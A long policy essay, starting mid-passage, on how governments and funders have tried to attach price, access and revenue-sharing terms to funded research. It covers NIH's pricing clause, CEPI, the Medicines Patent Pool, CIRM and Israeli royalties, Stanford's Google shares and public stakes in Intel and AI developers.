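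The developer would also risk some of its private inventions. If it had thought of a secret method earlier but first made it work during the run, that method would become a subject invention. Earlier successful tests on a smaller model might be enough to avoid this, but the developer would have to prove them. It might run such tests before signing, or refuse to include the run.

If the agency then demanded the weights, a developer that had accepted a clear term on access to them would probably have a weak claim for compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution can protect trade secrets as property. But a company that gave the government data, knowing how officials might use or disclose it, could not claim compensation when they did so. The developer's claim would be much stronger if the agency relied on the word "data" in a general grant rule,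 because the developer could argue that it had no fair warning.

Suppose the Pentagon agreed to pay $40 million for a model under a fixed-price contract, and the developer spent $2.04 billion to complete it. Under the clause on technical data, the parties ignore the extra $2 billion when they decide who paid for the development. If the weights were technical data and the clause applied, the government could claim unlimited rights from the start, on the basis that it had paid for all the development. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to frontier developers were also for fixed amounts, but they were other transactions, so this rule would apply only if the companies had agreed to it.

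## Do price and access promises in funding agreements hold?

A price or access condition in a funding agreement avoids the dispute over march-in, because the company accepts it before the work begins. But companies may refuse to sign, and those that sign may not meet the condition. The main American test of both risks began at NIH in 1989.

### The NIH pricing clause

In 1987 the drug company Burroughs Wellcome launched AZT, the first approved AIDS drug, at $8,000 to $10,000 a year per patient. Government scientists had helped to develop it, and the price angered patients and members of Congress. Two years later the Public Health Service, NIH's parent agency, added a pricing clause to exclusive licences for government-owned inventions and to cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), under which a federal laboratory and a company work on a project together. The company can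 contribute money, staff and materials, while the laboratory can contribute anything except money. The company gets the first chance to negotiate a licence to any invention that results.

The policy called for "a reasonable relationship between the pricing of a licensed product", the public money invested in it and "the health and safety needs of the public". NIH (1994) reprinted the wording in the report of two panels it had convened. Under the standard exclusive licence, the agency could ask the company for confidential documents showing this relationship. But the same paragraph protected the company's right to a reasonable profit and denied any agency the power "to set or dictate prices".

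The clause did not define a reasonable price or provide any procedure or penalty for an unreasonable one. NIH never enforced it before dropping it, according to Antiviral Agents Bulletin's *PHS/NIH Abandons "Reasonable Pricing" Licensing/CRADA Policy* (1995), whose publisher had argued against the clause. The agency also had very little opportunity to enforce it. When NIH announced the end of the clause in April 1995, its CRADAs had produced six products, and no company held an exclusive licence to any of them. A drug takes eight to twelve years on average to get from a licence to the market, according to NIH's *A Plan to Ensure Taxpayers' Interests are Protected* (2001). The clause lasted six years, so it could affect only drugs already close to approval.

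### Two drugs and an older bargain

Two such drugs reached the market under versions of the clause, both sold by Bristol-Myers Squibb. The first was ddI, an AIDS drug that NIH had invented and licensed to the company. Love (2026) reports in *Proposals for Reforms* that it went on sale in October 1991 at 30% to 40% less than AZT's launch price. Love, who directs KEI, criticized how NIH applied the clause at the time and still thinks NIH should have obtained more. The comparison with AZT also makes the clause look more effective than it was, because Burroughs Wellcome had already cut AZT's price by 1991.

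The second was Taxol, which became the best-selling cancer drug in history. NIH had no patent on the compound, but it had run most of the clinical trials that the company needed for approval. In 1991, Bristol-Myers Squibb agreed to consider the public investment and public health when it set the price. NIH left the usual provision that let it ask for evidence out of the agreement. It later told GAO that it had looked at other information and judged the price fair, but GAO could not evaluate the basis for that judgment. GAO found that in late 2002 Medicare paid 6.6 times as much for Taxol as federal agencies that bought it directly. The average ratio for other widely used cancer drugs was 3.0. Medicare's own payment rules probably explain part of that gap.

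The trade journal Pink Sheet saw a pattern in the two negotiations, in which the company would launch the drug within the price range of existing treatments, cut the price when new uses enlarged the market, and give the drug free to poor patients. The National Cancer Institute, which negotiated for NIH, had not put any such policy in writing. The clause seems to have given officials a reason to bring up price, and the result then depended on what they had to bargain with.

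In an older case, the government could demand a price cut because only it could extend a company's exclusive rights to a drug. Before the Bayh-Dole Act, the health department limited how long a company could have exclusive rights to an invention the department had funded. In 1983 Bristol-Myers asked for more time on cisplatin, a cancer drug that had come from research at Michigan State University, and other companies objected. According to Love, the government granted a shorter extension than Bristol-Myers wanted, and in return required it to cut the price by 30% and pay for cancer research.

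The original Bayh-Dole Act would have allowed similar bargains. It limited a large company's exclusive licence from a university to five years from first sale or eight years from the date of the licence, whichever came first, unless the agency approved a longer term. Congress removed the limit in 1984.

### Did the clause drive companies away?

Harold Varmus, the NIH director, said the clause had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without benefiting the public. About ten firms had told NIH they would not sign agreements containing it. Companies on the panels said they could not tell when or how the government might challenge a price. Some NIH scientists reported trouble getting research materials even outside formal agreements.

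The yearly figures below are NIH data reported in *The number of standard and material CRADAs executed by the NIH* (Love, 2021). In 1996, the year after the clause ended, NIH introduced a second type of agreement, the materials CRADA, which mainly lets its scientists obtain a company's compounds or other research materials.

| Fiscal year | Standard CRADAs | Materials CRADAs | Total | Pricing clause |
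|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 10 | – | 10 | No |
| 1988 | 20 | – | 20 | No |
| 1989 | 42 | – | 42 | Introduced |
| 1990 | 32 | – | 32 | Yes |
| 1991 | 26 | – | 26 | Yes |
| 1992 | 30 | – | 30 | Yes |
| 1993 | 41 | – | 41 | Yes |
| 1994 | 31 | – | 31 | Yes |
| 1995 | 32 | – | 32 | Dropped in April |
| 1996 | 44 | 43 | 87 | No |
| 1997 | 32 | 121 | 153 | No |
| 1998 | 43 | 106 | 149 | No |
| 1999 | 48 | 78 | 126 | No |
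| 2000 | 34 | 75 | 109 | No |

Opponents of price conditions point to the total number of agreements NIH signed, which rose from about 32 a year between 1990 and 1994 to about 125 a year between 1996 and 2000. NIH's 2001 report to Congress also attributed the flat numbers of the early 1990s to the clause and the later rebound to its removal. Conservatives for Property Rights, a campaign group, cited the jump to 153 agreements in 1997 as a warning when the government was revising its march-in rules in 2021.

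Love replies that most of the increase came from the new materials agreements. NIH signed 32 standard CRADAs in 1997, the same number as in 1995. The number of materials agreements fell to 14 in 2019, even though no pricing clause was in force, so other factors clearly affect the count.

Love is right about the totals, but standard agreements rose by about a quarter, from an average of 32 a year in 1990–1994 to 40 a year in 1996–2000. That would be consistent with the clause having deterred a few partners a year, but other changes could also explain it. NIH's budget grew quickly, and the number of standard agreements per billion dollars of budget fell from about 3.5 to 2.8. The biotechnology industry was also doing badly while the clause was in force, and companies short of money sign fewer research deals whatever the terms. An index of the industry's share prices lost half its value between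 1992 and 1994, then rose almost eightfold by 2000.

The years before 1990 give the deterrence argument a little more support. The number of agreements doubled in both 1988 and 1989, then fell once the clause was in place. But CRADAs were new, and their number could not have kept doubling indefinitely. In 1994, Barbara McGarey of NIH's technology transfer office said that the numbers were not falling, but that this did not rule out an effect from the clause, according to BioWorld's *The reasonable pricing clause controversy*. She was right, because nobody counted the agreements that companies declined to negotiate. The figures also don't show whether the firms that stayed away had the most valuable compounds.

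Law professor Rebecca Wolitz also finds the evidence of deterrence weak (Wolitz (2026), in *What We Are Owed*). The figures support at most a modest loss of partners in return for modest concessions on two prices. NIH gave up those concessions too because, according to Love, it also waived the clause in agreements that companies had already signed.

The finding that probably applies best to AI is the uncertainty that companies complained about. A vague promise of a reasonable price worried investors, yet gave NIH almost nothing it could enforce. The number of refusals is a much poorer guide, because frontier developers need government research agreements far less than many drug companies needed NIH's scientists and trial results.

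### Later American attempts

In August 2023 the US health department agreed to pay up to about $326 million towards a new antibody to prevent COVID-19 from the drug company Regeneron. The money was provided under an "other transaction" agreement and would cover up to 70% of certain clinical development costs, according to Regeneron. The company promised that if it sold the antibody, the US list price would be no higher than the retail price in comparable markets, as reported in Healthcare Purchasing News' *HHS announces details of partnership with Regeneron to develop life-saving monoclonal antibodies*.

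This was far more specific than the NIH clause, because anyone can compare two prices. But the company could comply by raising its foreign prices or by selling only in the United States at first, or it could dispute which markets are comparable. Three scholars whom Wolitz cites called the clause "legally porous". It has had no known effect on prices so far, because it applies only if the antibody reaches the market.

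The promise did have a political effect. Senator Bernie Sanders had been holding up the confirmation of a new NIH director over drug prices but let it go ahead after the deal, according to Citeline's *Price Caps In Regeneron's COVID Monoclonal Deal With HHS*. That December, the department's emergency preparedness office said fair pricing would become a standard part of its contract negotiations.

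NIH took a different approach with its own inventions. Many members of its 1994 panel wanted to replace the pricing clause with an "accessibility plan", and 30 years later the agency adopted something similar. Under its access planning policy, a company applying for certain commercial licences must describe the steps it will take to help patients get any drug or device that results. The company chooses the steps, which might concern price, supply or distribution.

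The Biden administration issued NIH's access planning policy on 10 January 2025, ten days before it left office. The Trump administration postponed the start date in March (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025), then reissued the policy in July to fit its own priorities (NIH, 2025). The policy took effect on 1 October 2025, as NIH announced. UAEM called it "an important win" in *NIH Access Planning Goes Into Effect* (2025). Pricing and access measures rarely survive a change of party in the White House, and this policy's flexibility probably helped.

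The policy covers only inventions made in NIH's own laboratories. In 2001 those laboratories received about 10% of NIH's budget, while outside researchers received 84%. If it still takes eight years or more to get from a licence to a drug, nobody will know until the mid-2030s whether companies keep to their plans.

Representative Val Hoyle and 11 co-sponsors introduced a bill in August 2026 (H.R. 10094) that would set a general rule requiring reasonable prices for medical products developed with federal research support. The health secretary could waive the requirement after publishing an economic analysis and holding a public hearing. The waiver addresses the main objection to the 1989 clause, which was that a standard term would block some worthwhile projects. The bill covers only biomedical products and services, so it would not help with AI in general.

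### The Gates Foundation

The Gates Foundation requires the researchers and companies it funds to commit to what it calls global access. They must promptly share what they learn and make the resulting products available at an affordable price to the people in developing countries who most need them. The foundation often also takes a licence so that it can have someone else supply those countries if the recipient does not. When it invests in a company, the agreement may let it require the company to buy back the foundation's shares after a serious breach.

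The best example of a kept promise is a vaccine against meningitis A, which used to cause large epidemics across the Sahel. In 2001 the foundation gave $70 million to a project run by the World Health Organization and PATH, a nonprofit group. African health officials said they could not afford more than about 50 cents a dose. Large Western manufacturers were not interested at that price, so the project went to the Serum Institute of India. Serum agreed to the price in return for help running the trials and a production method from a US government laboratory. The vaccine came out in 2010 at under 50 cents a dose, and more than 300 million people have since received it. Meningitis A has almost disappeared from the region.

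Nobody had to enforce that promise. Serum had accepted a specific price before it received the technology, and it expected large orders at that price. The project also controlled the know-how, so it could have taken the work elsewhere.

A later promise by the same company held on price but not on supply. In 2020 Serum agreed to sell COVID-19 vaccines for poorer countries at no more than $3 a dose through COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, and the foundation put up $300 million to expand production. During a severe wave of infections in spring 2021, India stopped most vaccine exports, and COVAX did not receive Serum's doses again until November. The foundation's contract with Serum did not bind the Indian government. A government could likewise restrict foreign access to an AI model, whatever its developer had promised a funder.

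Most of the foundation's agreements are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how often it has had to insist on its terms. The public successes may therefore give too favourable a picture.

### CEPI and Moderna

Governments and foundations set up the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) in 2017 to fund vaccines against epidemic diseases. Its first access policy had detailed terms on prices, intellectual property and CEPI's right to step in if a developer failed. Large vaccine companies objected, and in December 2018 CEPI replaced the policy with a much shorter statement of principle that vaccines should reach people when and where they were needed, regardless of ability to pay. CEPI would negotiate the details with each developer. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that CEPI had given up its means of holding companies to the principle.

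In January 2020 CEPI agreed to pay about $1 million for the first trial batch of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Moderna accepted CEPI's access principles in general terms, but no published provision set a price, quantity or delivery date. The US government later provided well over a thousand times as much money, and its contracts secured doses for Americans.

Moderna did not agree to supply COVAX until May 2021, about five months after its vaccine went into use in the United States. The contract covered up to 500 million doses, but only 34 million were due that year. The *New York Times* reported in October 2021 that about one million doses of the vaccine had reached low-income countries, and that some middle-income countries were paying $27 to $30 a dose, while the United States had paid $15 to $16.50. CEPI took no public action against Moderna. It had little to enforce, since the company could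 claim to support the principle while serving richer customers first.

With so little money at stake, CEPI probably could not have obtained much more in January 2020. But it could have asked for a stated share of any doses, and Moderna would have given up little by agreeing, because nobody knew whether the vaccine would work. CEPI obtained a term of this kind in December 2025, when it offered Moderna up to $54.3 million for late-stage trials of an H5 influenza vaccine after the US government had cancelled its own support. Moderna promised to reserve 20% of its production of the vaccine for low- and middle-income countries at an affordable price if a flu pandemic comes. The promise is untested, but because it specifies a quantity, it would be clear whether Moderna had kept it.

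Buyers have had more success enforcing agreements when they have paid in advance. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that bought for COVAX, paid Novavax about $700 million up front for vaccines that the company was late in getting approved. Each side accused the other of breaking the contract, and they went to arbitration. In February 2024 Novavax settled, agreeing to pay $75 million at once and up to $400 million over the following years. Gavi had a signed purchase order and money to claim back, which CEPI did not have with Moderna.

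### The Medicines Patent Pool

The Medicines Patent Pool obtains licences from drug companies and passes them on to makers of generic drugs, who may then sell the drugs in an agreed list of poorer countries. Unitaid, an international health funder, set it up in 2010. NIH was the first patent holder to contribute, with patents related to the HIV drug darunavir, and the drug company Gilead followed in 2011. The pool has since added drugs for hepatitis C, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and cancer.

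The Medicines Patent Pool's most important licence covers dolutegravir, now the standard HIV treatment in most of the world. ViiV Healthcare, which owns the drug, signed the licence in 2014, soon after the drug was first approved. By 2017 generic companies were offering a daily pill combining dolutegravir with two other drugs for about $75 a year, and by 2023 the price was below $45.

Researchers have measured the pool's effects better than those of any comparable scheme. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman compared the same drugs before and after they entered the pool, and found a large and immediate increase in licences to generic companies but a much smaller increase in products launched and sold. Licences cover many countries, so a company that wants to sell in only a few gets permission for the rest as well. Lucy Xiaolu Wang found that the generic share of drug purchases rose by about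 seven percentage points after a drug entered the pool.

Sébastien Morin and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet Public Health* in 2022 that the dolutegravir licence would prevent about 150,000 deaths and save about $3 billion between 2017 and 2032. This modelled estimate depends on an assumption about how quickly generic versions would have arrived without the pool, and some of the researchers worked for the pool. The findings on licences and purchases are firmer because they rest on recorded transactions.

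No law makes a company join the pool. Companies join mainly because they give up very little. They earn most of their money in rich countries, which the licences exclude, and they can often collect a small royalty on sales in middle-income countries. Joining also protects them from criticism and makes it less likely that a government will issue a compulsory licence. Gilead had a further reason, because India had refused it key patents on its HIV drug tenofovir in 2009. Companies have been more reluctant to include middle-income countries with many paying patients, such as Brazil and China. Some patent owners have refused to join at all, and neither Moderna nor Pfizer put its COVID-19 vaccine in the pool.

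The same reasoning suggests that frontier developers would have less to gain from a pool. A drug company needs local manufacturers and distributors to sell cheaply in dozens of poor countries, whereas an AI developer can lower its price there by itself and keep control of the model, as OpenAI did with a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India in 2025. The licences also depend on keeping cheap pills out of rich markets, which companies do with different packaging and contract terms. It would be much harder to keep copied model weights out of those markets.

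### Access programmes for AI researchers

AI developers already offer academic researchers free or discounted use of their models. These programmes are mostly voluntary, so they show what companies promise when no public funder sets the terms. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined what the companies commit to in their public documents.

Olga Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, collected the published terms of 15 programmes on 19 September 2026 and kept the ten that met her criteria. Frontier developers ran six, a US public agency ran one, and universities or a regional consortium ran three. Some gave user accounts, known as seats, and others gave credits for buying model use or computing power. Two separate AI-assisted passes coded each programme on ten points, such as who could apply, how long access lasted and who was responsible for misuse.

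Nine of the ten stated who was eligible, but the terms were much vaguer about what happened after an award.

| Question | Programmes whose public terms gave no clear answer |
|---|---|
| How long does access last? | 6 of 10 |
| Does anyone measure use or results? | 7 of 10 |
| Who is liable for how people use it? | 5 or 7 of 10, depending on the coding pass |
| Can the researcher start work without further approval from the university? | 8 or 9 of 10, depending on the coding pass |

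The four programmes that stated a period offered a year, though one of them offered about six months for high-risk work. Three programmes had some measure of use or results. The University of Toronto and a Connecticut consortium ran two of them. The third, OpenAI's, relied on general figures about ChatGPT in science, so none of the six company programmes published results for its own recipients.

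Lavinda also followed one award of 25 seats to a research group at an American university, which required a review of even free AI tools. Lavinda, the researcher who sent in the request, received an automatic ticket number and had heard nothing more after 18 days. One case cannot show how common such delays are, but it shows that a company can count an award as access before the university has approved anyone to use it.

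The study covers documents, so it cannot show that any company broke a promise, ended access early or served its recipients badly. A programme with no stated duration might run for years. The sample is also small, covering ten mostly American programmes on a single date, and these programmes change quickly. The findings on duration and measurement are the most reliable, since both passes reached the same totals. The passes agreed on only five programmes when judging whether a researcher could start work directly. Both passes relied on AI, so they may also share mistakes that human coders would not make.

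Within those limits, the study shows that most of these programmes promise too little for anyone to tell whether they have delivered. A recipient who loses access after a few months would often have no stated term to cite. The developer also keeps full control of the model, so the researchers receive a benefit but have no say in decisions about the model.

Lavinda suggests that programmes record how many awards lead to real use, how long that takes, whether the university has approved the work, and whether it is still going after about 90 days. Developers could collect most of this easily because they already log each account's use. These records would help because a count of seats awarded could overstate actual use, just as the Medicines Patent Pool's licences increased far more than drug sales did.

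## Have governments got money back from what they funded?

Instead of a lower price, a funder can ask for a share of the income. This is easier to check than a promise of access, because the funder can see whether it has been paid. The record is mixed. California's stem cell agency has received about a third of a cent in royalties for each dollar it awarded. Israel has probably recovered much more, because its grants work more like loans. One of the best-known payments for publicly funded computing research was for the search method behind Google, and it went to Stanford University rather than the federal agencies that had supported the work.

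### California's share of drug sales

California voters created the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) in 2004 and let it borrow $3 billion for stem cell research. In 2020 they gave it another $5.5 billion. Recipients own their inventions, but whoever sells a resulting product owes the state part of the revenue. CIRM's *Intellectual Property, Revenue Sharing, Loan Conversion, March-In Rights, Pricing Primer* (2025) sets out the terms for grants made after 4 September 2018. The seller pays 0.1% of its revenue from the product for each $1 million awarded. Payments stop after ten years or when they reach nine times the award, whichever comes first.

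The rate rises in proportion to the award, so for every project the state gets its money back only if the product sells at least $1 billion in ten years. After an $8 million award, for example, the seller pays 0.8%, or $8 million on $1 billion in sales. Payments reach the cap at $9 billion in sales. The seller of a very successful drug may then owe 1% of each year's revenue above $500 million until the last patent on a CIRM-funded invention expires. A drug selling $2 billion a year would bring in $15 million a year.

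Some recipients can leave the scheme by turning their award into a loan, and how much they repay depends on when they do it. A company with a preclinical cell therapy repays 60% of the award if it chooses the loan before its first Phase 1 results. A company with another kind of drug repays the whole award, plus interest at 20% a year above a benchmark rate, if it waits until just before the results of its final trial. This makes it expensive to wait until a drug looks like a success and then leave to avoid the royalty.

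The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) had awarded $5.03 billion by 31 March 2026, according to *FY 26-27 Research Budget* (Lewis, 2026). It had received $17.6 million in royalties and $77.8 million in loan repayments and interest, together about 1.9% of the awards. It earned $69.3 million, about four times its royalties, in interest on bond money it was holding. CIRM (2026) also told its board that it had recovered $572 million, but this was unspent or cancelled grant money, not income from research.

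Almost nine-tenths of CIRM's royalties came from one payment by Stanford. CIRM announced the $15.6 million payment in January 2022, according to Capitol Weekly's *State stem cell agency's first royalties*. Until then its royalties had totalled $557,292. A study commissioned by the 2004 campaign had predicted up to $1.1 billion.

Stanford owed the money because the drug company Gilead had bought Forty Seven, a company built on Stanford cancer research, for $4.7 billion. CIRM had funded the work with $15 million directly and $30 million indirectly. The sale had brought Stanford $67 million by 2020, and its researcher Irv Weissman $191 million.

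The drug never reached the market, and Gilead stopped developing it for blood cancers in 2024. California got its $15.6 million only because older terms gave the state part of a university's licensing income. The current terms require no payment before the first sale of a product, so the state would apparently get nothing from the same deal today. Jeff Sheehy, then a CIRM director, complained in 2020 that state law prevented California from holding shares as a venture capitalist would. Shares in Forty Seven would have made the state money whether or not the drug worked.

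Royalties of this kind are also irregular. CIRM's *Independent Auditor's Reports, Management's Discussion and Analysis, Basic Financial Statements* (2026) recorded $125,000 in licensing and royalty income in the year to June 2023 and none the following year. CIRM told the California Stem Cell Report, a newsletter that follows the agency, that it had never expected to recover the original $3 billion this way, because very few companies would have accepted the terms needed. That may be true, but California has not tested how much more companies would have paid.

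### Israel's repayable grants

The Israel Innovation Authority, which funds research and development in companies, gives start-ups conditional grants. If the funded project earns money, the company pays 3% to 5% of its annual revenue until it has repaid the grant with interest. Otherwise it owes nothing. The state loses the whole grant on each failure and recovers only the grant and interest on an ordinary success, so the scheme would lose money if all its companies stayed in Israel.

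By the late 1990s, the predecessor of Israel's Innovation Authority was collecting royalties equal to roughly a third of what it paid out in new grants each year. That share is not directly comparable with California's 1.9%, because Israel funds many industries and often supports products that are closer to sale.

Israel also requires companies to do the funded research in Israel and to get the Authority's approval before selling the resulting know-how abroad. The charge for such a sale is broadly the state's share of the research spending multiplied by the sale price, minus royalties already paid. It cannot fall below the grant plus interest or exceed six times that amount. The ceiling drops to three times if the buyer keeps the research jobs in Israel for at least three years.

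Suppose a start-up received $2 million of its $20 million research budget from the Authority, and a foreign company buys its technology for $300 million. Leaving aside interest and earlier royalties, the start-up would owe $30 million under the formula, but the ceiling reduces this to $12 million, or $6 million if the jobs stay. Between 2005 and 2024, the median start-up that moved know-how abroad paid less than 1.5 times its grant.

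The charge is therefore a weak barrier to the sale of a valuable company. The approval requirement could matter more, since an official can refuse the sale. Israel has loosened some of its rules. Solomon, in *Israel Innovation Authority eases rules on tech firms*, reported that companies could license their technology abroad without having to return their grants. Making products abroad can still raise the total royalty to 150% of the grant, according to the law firm Goldfarb's *Revisions to the Israeli Innovation Authority Rules*.

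In December 2025, the Authority's governing council debated charging royalties to companies that join research consortia with universities, and members disagreed over whether royalties drive companies away. According to the Hebrew minutes, Israel Innovation Authority's *פרוטוקול ישיבת מועצת הרשות הלאומית לחדשנות טכנולוגית* (2026), the chair, Alon Stopel, said that two large companies had stopped applying to a related programme for moving university research into industry because of its royalties, even though the programme had not yet begun to charge them. Another member doubted that royalties would discourage applicants and said that a company that succeeds with public money should return it, because the state shared the risk.

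As a compromise, the council approved royalties at half the usual rate on new consortium applications from 30 June 2026, with a review after three years. Two companies are not much evidence, and the minutes omit their names and the amounts they would have owed. But the review could give Israel a record of how applications changed when a royalty began, which California lacks.

The Israel Innovation Authority has meanwhile been moving towards investment. It closed its R&D Fund at the end of 2025, according to its *Innovation Authority Activity in 2025*. Under another programme, it adds about $140 million of public money in all to what pension funds and similar institutions invest in Israeli venture capital.

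### Stanford's shares in Google

In 1994 Stanford joined a federal programme to build digital libraries. Stanford and five other universities each received about $800,000 a year, according to Stanford Magazine's *Net Assets*. The grant proposal did not mention the internet. While working on his doctorate at Stanford, Larry Page invented PageRank, which estimates a web page's importance from the links that point to it. Stanford owned the patent, as the Bayh-Dole Act allowed.

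Page and his fellow student Sergey Brin first tried to sell the technology. Nobody would pay the $1 million asking price, although the software company Novell reportedly offered half, according to Stanford Magazine's *Starting Up*. They founded Google in 1998, and Stanford gave the company an exclusive licence. Stanford later said it did so because it had already marketed the software widely and Google was willing to spend heavily on improving it. In return, the university received royalties and nearly 2 million shares, according to Science|Business' *A licence to print money*.

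Stanford earned about $340 million from Google, according to *OTL overview*, a presentation by the university's licensing office. About $336 million came from shares, leaving about $4 million from cash royalties. The shares earned far more because their value rose with the whole company. In 1997 nobody could have set a fair royalty for an invention that companies would not buy for $1 million, but a shareholder did not need to know its value in advance.

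Stanford sold its 1.8 million Google shares early. After the stock splits of 2014 and 2022, they would have become about 72 million shares, worth more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. A government with the same shares would also have had to decide when to sell, probably under pressure to spend the money.

Results like this are extremely rare. Google, the Cohen-Boyer patents and a set of antibody patents produced about $1.1 billion of the $1.7 billion that Stanford earned from licensing by 2014. The university counted only 3 big winners in 10,000 inventions. A funder that takes a share of everything should expect nearly all of its income to come from a few projects, which it probably won't be able to identify when it signs the agreements.

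| | California | Israel | Stanford and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | 0.1% of sales per $1 million awarded, for up to ten years | 3–5% of revenue until the company repays the grant with interest | Shares and a small royalty in return for an exclusive licence |
| Receipts | $17.6 million in royalties and $77.8 million from loans, on $5.03 billion of awards | Roughly a third of new grants each year in the late 1990s | About $340 million |
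| Who received the money | The state | The state | The university, which shares licensing income with its inventors |
| Control over the technology | None from the revenue share | Approval before know-how moves abroad | Little while Google's licence was exclusive |

A revenue share would work differently for a frontier developer, because its sales can be far larger than a drug's. Suppose a state gave $10 million on California's terms to a company with Anthropic's revenue of $17 billion a quarter. The company would owe 1% of its sales and reach the $90 million cap in about seven weeks. The state would get back nine times what it gave, at little cost to the company. The two sides would probably argue over which sales counted, because developers replace their models often and mix funded methods with many others. Owning shares in the company would avoid that argument, because their value does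 not depend on tracing income to one invention.

### Washington asks for half

In September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios that taxpayers should receive half the profit from university patents based on federal research. He had sent a letter threatening Harvard's patents a month earlier. Zhang reports that Lutnick wanted to start with a few universities and then reach a "master deal" with the rest. He compared the government to an investor that had paid for an entire private business, and claimed that the money would pay for Social Security.

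American universities together earn a few billion dollars a year from licensing, so half of that would be around a thousandth of the $2 trillion deficit he mentioned. The demand would also be hard to reconcile with the Bayh-Dole Act's rules on how universities must use their royalties. The administration's settlements with Columbia and Brown did not mention patents.

Soon after the interview, NIST warned in a broad call for research proposals that the department might ask recipients for royalties or a share of their income, to earn the government a return on its investment. This approach is more promising legally because applicants learn of the condition before they take the money. It would be safest in other transaction agreements, which fall outside the Act.

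The main replies came from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, and the Bayh-Dole Coalition, which defends the Act. The foundation's Stephen Ezell wrote that the federal government already gets 20 times more in tax from university research parks than it would from half of university royalties. The coalition pointed to the jobs and start-ups created under the Act. According to the coalition's newer figures, federally funded university and nonprofit research generated $3.3 trillion in economic output between 1996 and 2025 (Palmer, 2026, *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds*).

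Those figures show that the public gets something back, but they overstate how much depends on the Act. The underlying data are self-reported. Gross output also counts sales between companies at each stage of production, and the coalition's own estimate for 2021 to 2025 falls from $577 billion to $288 billion when measured as a contribution to GDP. Some of the companies in research parks do not use federally funded inventions, and some of their employees would have worked and paid tax elsewhere.

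The tax argument is also weaker for AI developers than for established drug companies. A developer that loses money pays little or no tax on profits, however much its customers spend, but a royalty on revenue would bring in money. The government would still collect income tax from the developer's staff and tax from its profitable suppliers while the developer was losing money.

The coalition also objects that a repayment clause would discourage companies from licensing inventions. It notes that Congress dropped the repayment clause from the Bayh-Dole Act after agencies warned of this effect. But agency forecasts from before 1980 are not evidence of what companies would do. Israel's experience is a better guide, and it suggests a few large firms may leave even when repayment rates are modest.

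Thomas Woodson, who described that abandoned clause in Issues in Science and Technology, wants to revive it with three stages of payment. A start-up would pay nothing until it had recovered its early costs, then perhaps 5% to 10% of its profits until the government had received some multiple of its investment. Companies with very large sales, say over $500 million a year, would pay about 20% of their profits until the patents expired. He names PageRank as the kind of success he has in mind.

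In 2010 Google's net profit was $8.5 billion, so a 20% share would have brought the government $1.7 billion in one year, five times what Stanford received in total. But Google might have refused a licence on those terms and looked for another way to rank pages, and its investors would have had good reason to insist that it do so. Woodson's early stages avoid this problem, but the last one makes it much worse.

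The economist Dean Baker disagrees with Woodson's approach. In *Rethinking the Bayh–Dole Act* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he argues that the government should pay for drug development through to approval and then let any manufacturer make the drug cheaply. He says that giving the state a share of the income would leave in place the patent monopolies that distort research and encourage companies to mislead patients and doctors. Any revenue share could also give the government less reason to use other rights, such as march-in, to lower prices, because the treasury would gain from high ones.

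New York City has gone further than the federal government. In October 2026 it awarded New York University $29.2 million towards a quantum technology laboratory, and the university will add $255 million. *Revenue Shares and a Seat at the Table* (Custer, 2026) reports that the city will share in revenue from technologies developed at the laboratory and have seats on its executive board. In November the city agreed a ten-year revenue share with Vanderbilt University, which will match the city's $15.8 million for two engineering laboratories in Manhattan.

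The city is paying only about a tenth of the quantum laboratory's cost, so it has negotiated quite a lot for its money. The seats give it some influence over how the laboratory runs, but not over companies that later sell the laboratory's inventions. Neither agreement has had time to produce income. If they follow the pattern at Stanford, most of the inventions will earn nothing, and the city may wait many years to find out whether it owns a share of one that does.

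### How grants to Intel became shares

The federal government has recently preferred shares to royalties. Under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidises chip factories in the United States, it had promised Intel billions of dollars in grants. In August 2025 the Trump administration took 433.3 million Intel shares, about 10% of the company, in place of $8.9 billion it had awarded but not yet paid. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* gives the price as $20.47 a share. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, giving the government a paper gain of nearly $2 billion.

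The government received no board seats and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its business making chips for other companies. This right is the closest thing in the agreement to a control clause, since it makes such a sale expensive for existing shareholders.

The agreement also cancelled repayment and profit-sharing terms on $2.2 billion Intel had already received. Under the original CHIPS rules, a large recipient whose project earned much more than forecast had to pay part of the excess to the government. The government therefore swapped a limited claim on some profits for a share in the whole company, including its losses. Intel had been losing money, so the old claim might have been worth very little.

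Intel's share price was about $37 at the end of 2025, which made the government's full stake worth about $16 billion. Each $1 change in the share price changes the stake's value by about $433 million. The government can spend this gain only if it sells, and selling so many shares could lower the price.

President Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive two weeks before the deal. The government did not yet own shares in the company, so its influence came from Intel's need for the grants and from federal power over tariffs, export licences and military purchases.

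Most of the Intel money was for factories, but Washington has used a similar approach for technology still in development. In December 2025 the Commerce Department agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up designing lasers for making advanced chips, in exchange for shares. The xLight deal is a closer precedent than Intel's for a research award to an AI developer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimated that the administration held some kind of stake in roughly 20 companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

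Some of these stakes are "golden shares", which carry special powers and may carry no claim on profits. The one in US Steel lets the president block decisions such as moving the company's headquarters, but it gives the government no income. The Intel stake could produce income, with very little control over the company.

### Public stakes in AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a "public wealth fund" that would give Americans a direct share in the growth of AI. In early July the *Financial Times* reported that the company had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same proportion, according to Tom's Hardware. The model was Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. A 5% stake in OpenAI would have been worth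 about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation. The talks were at an early stage, and Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would take part.

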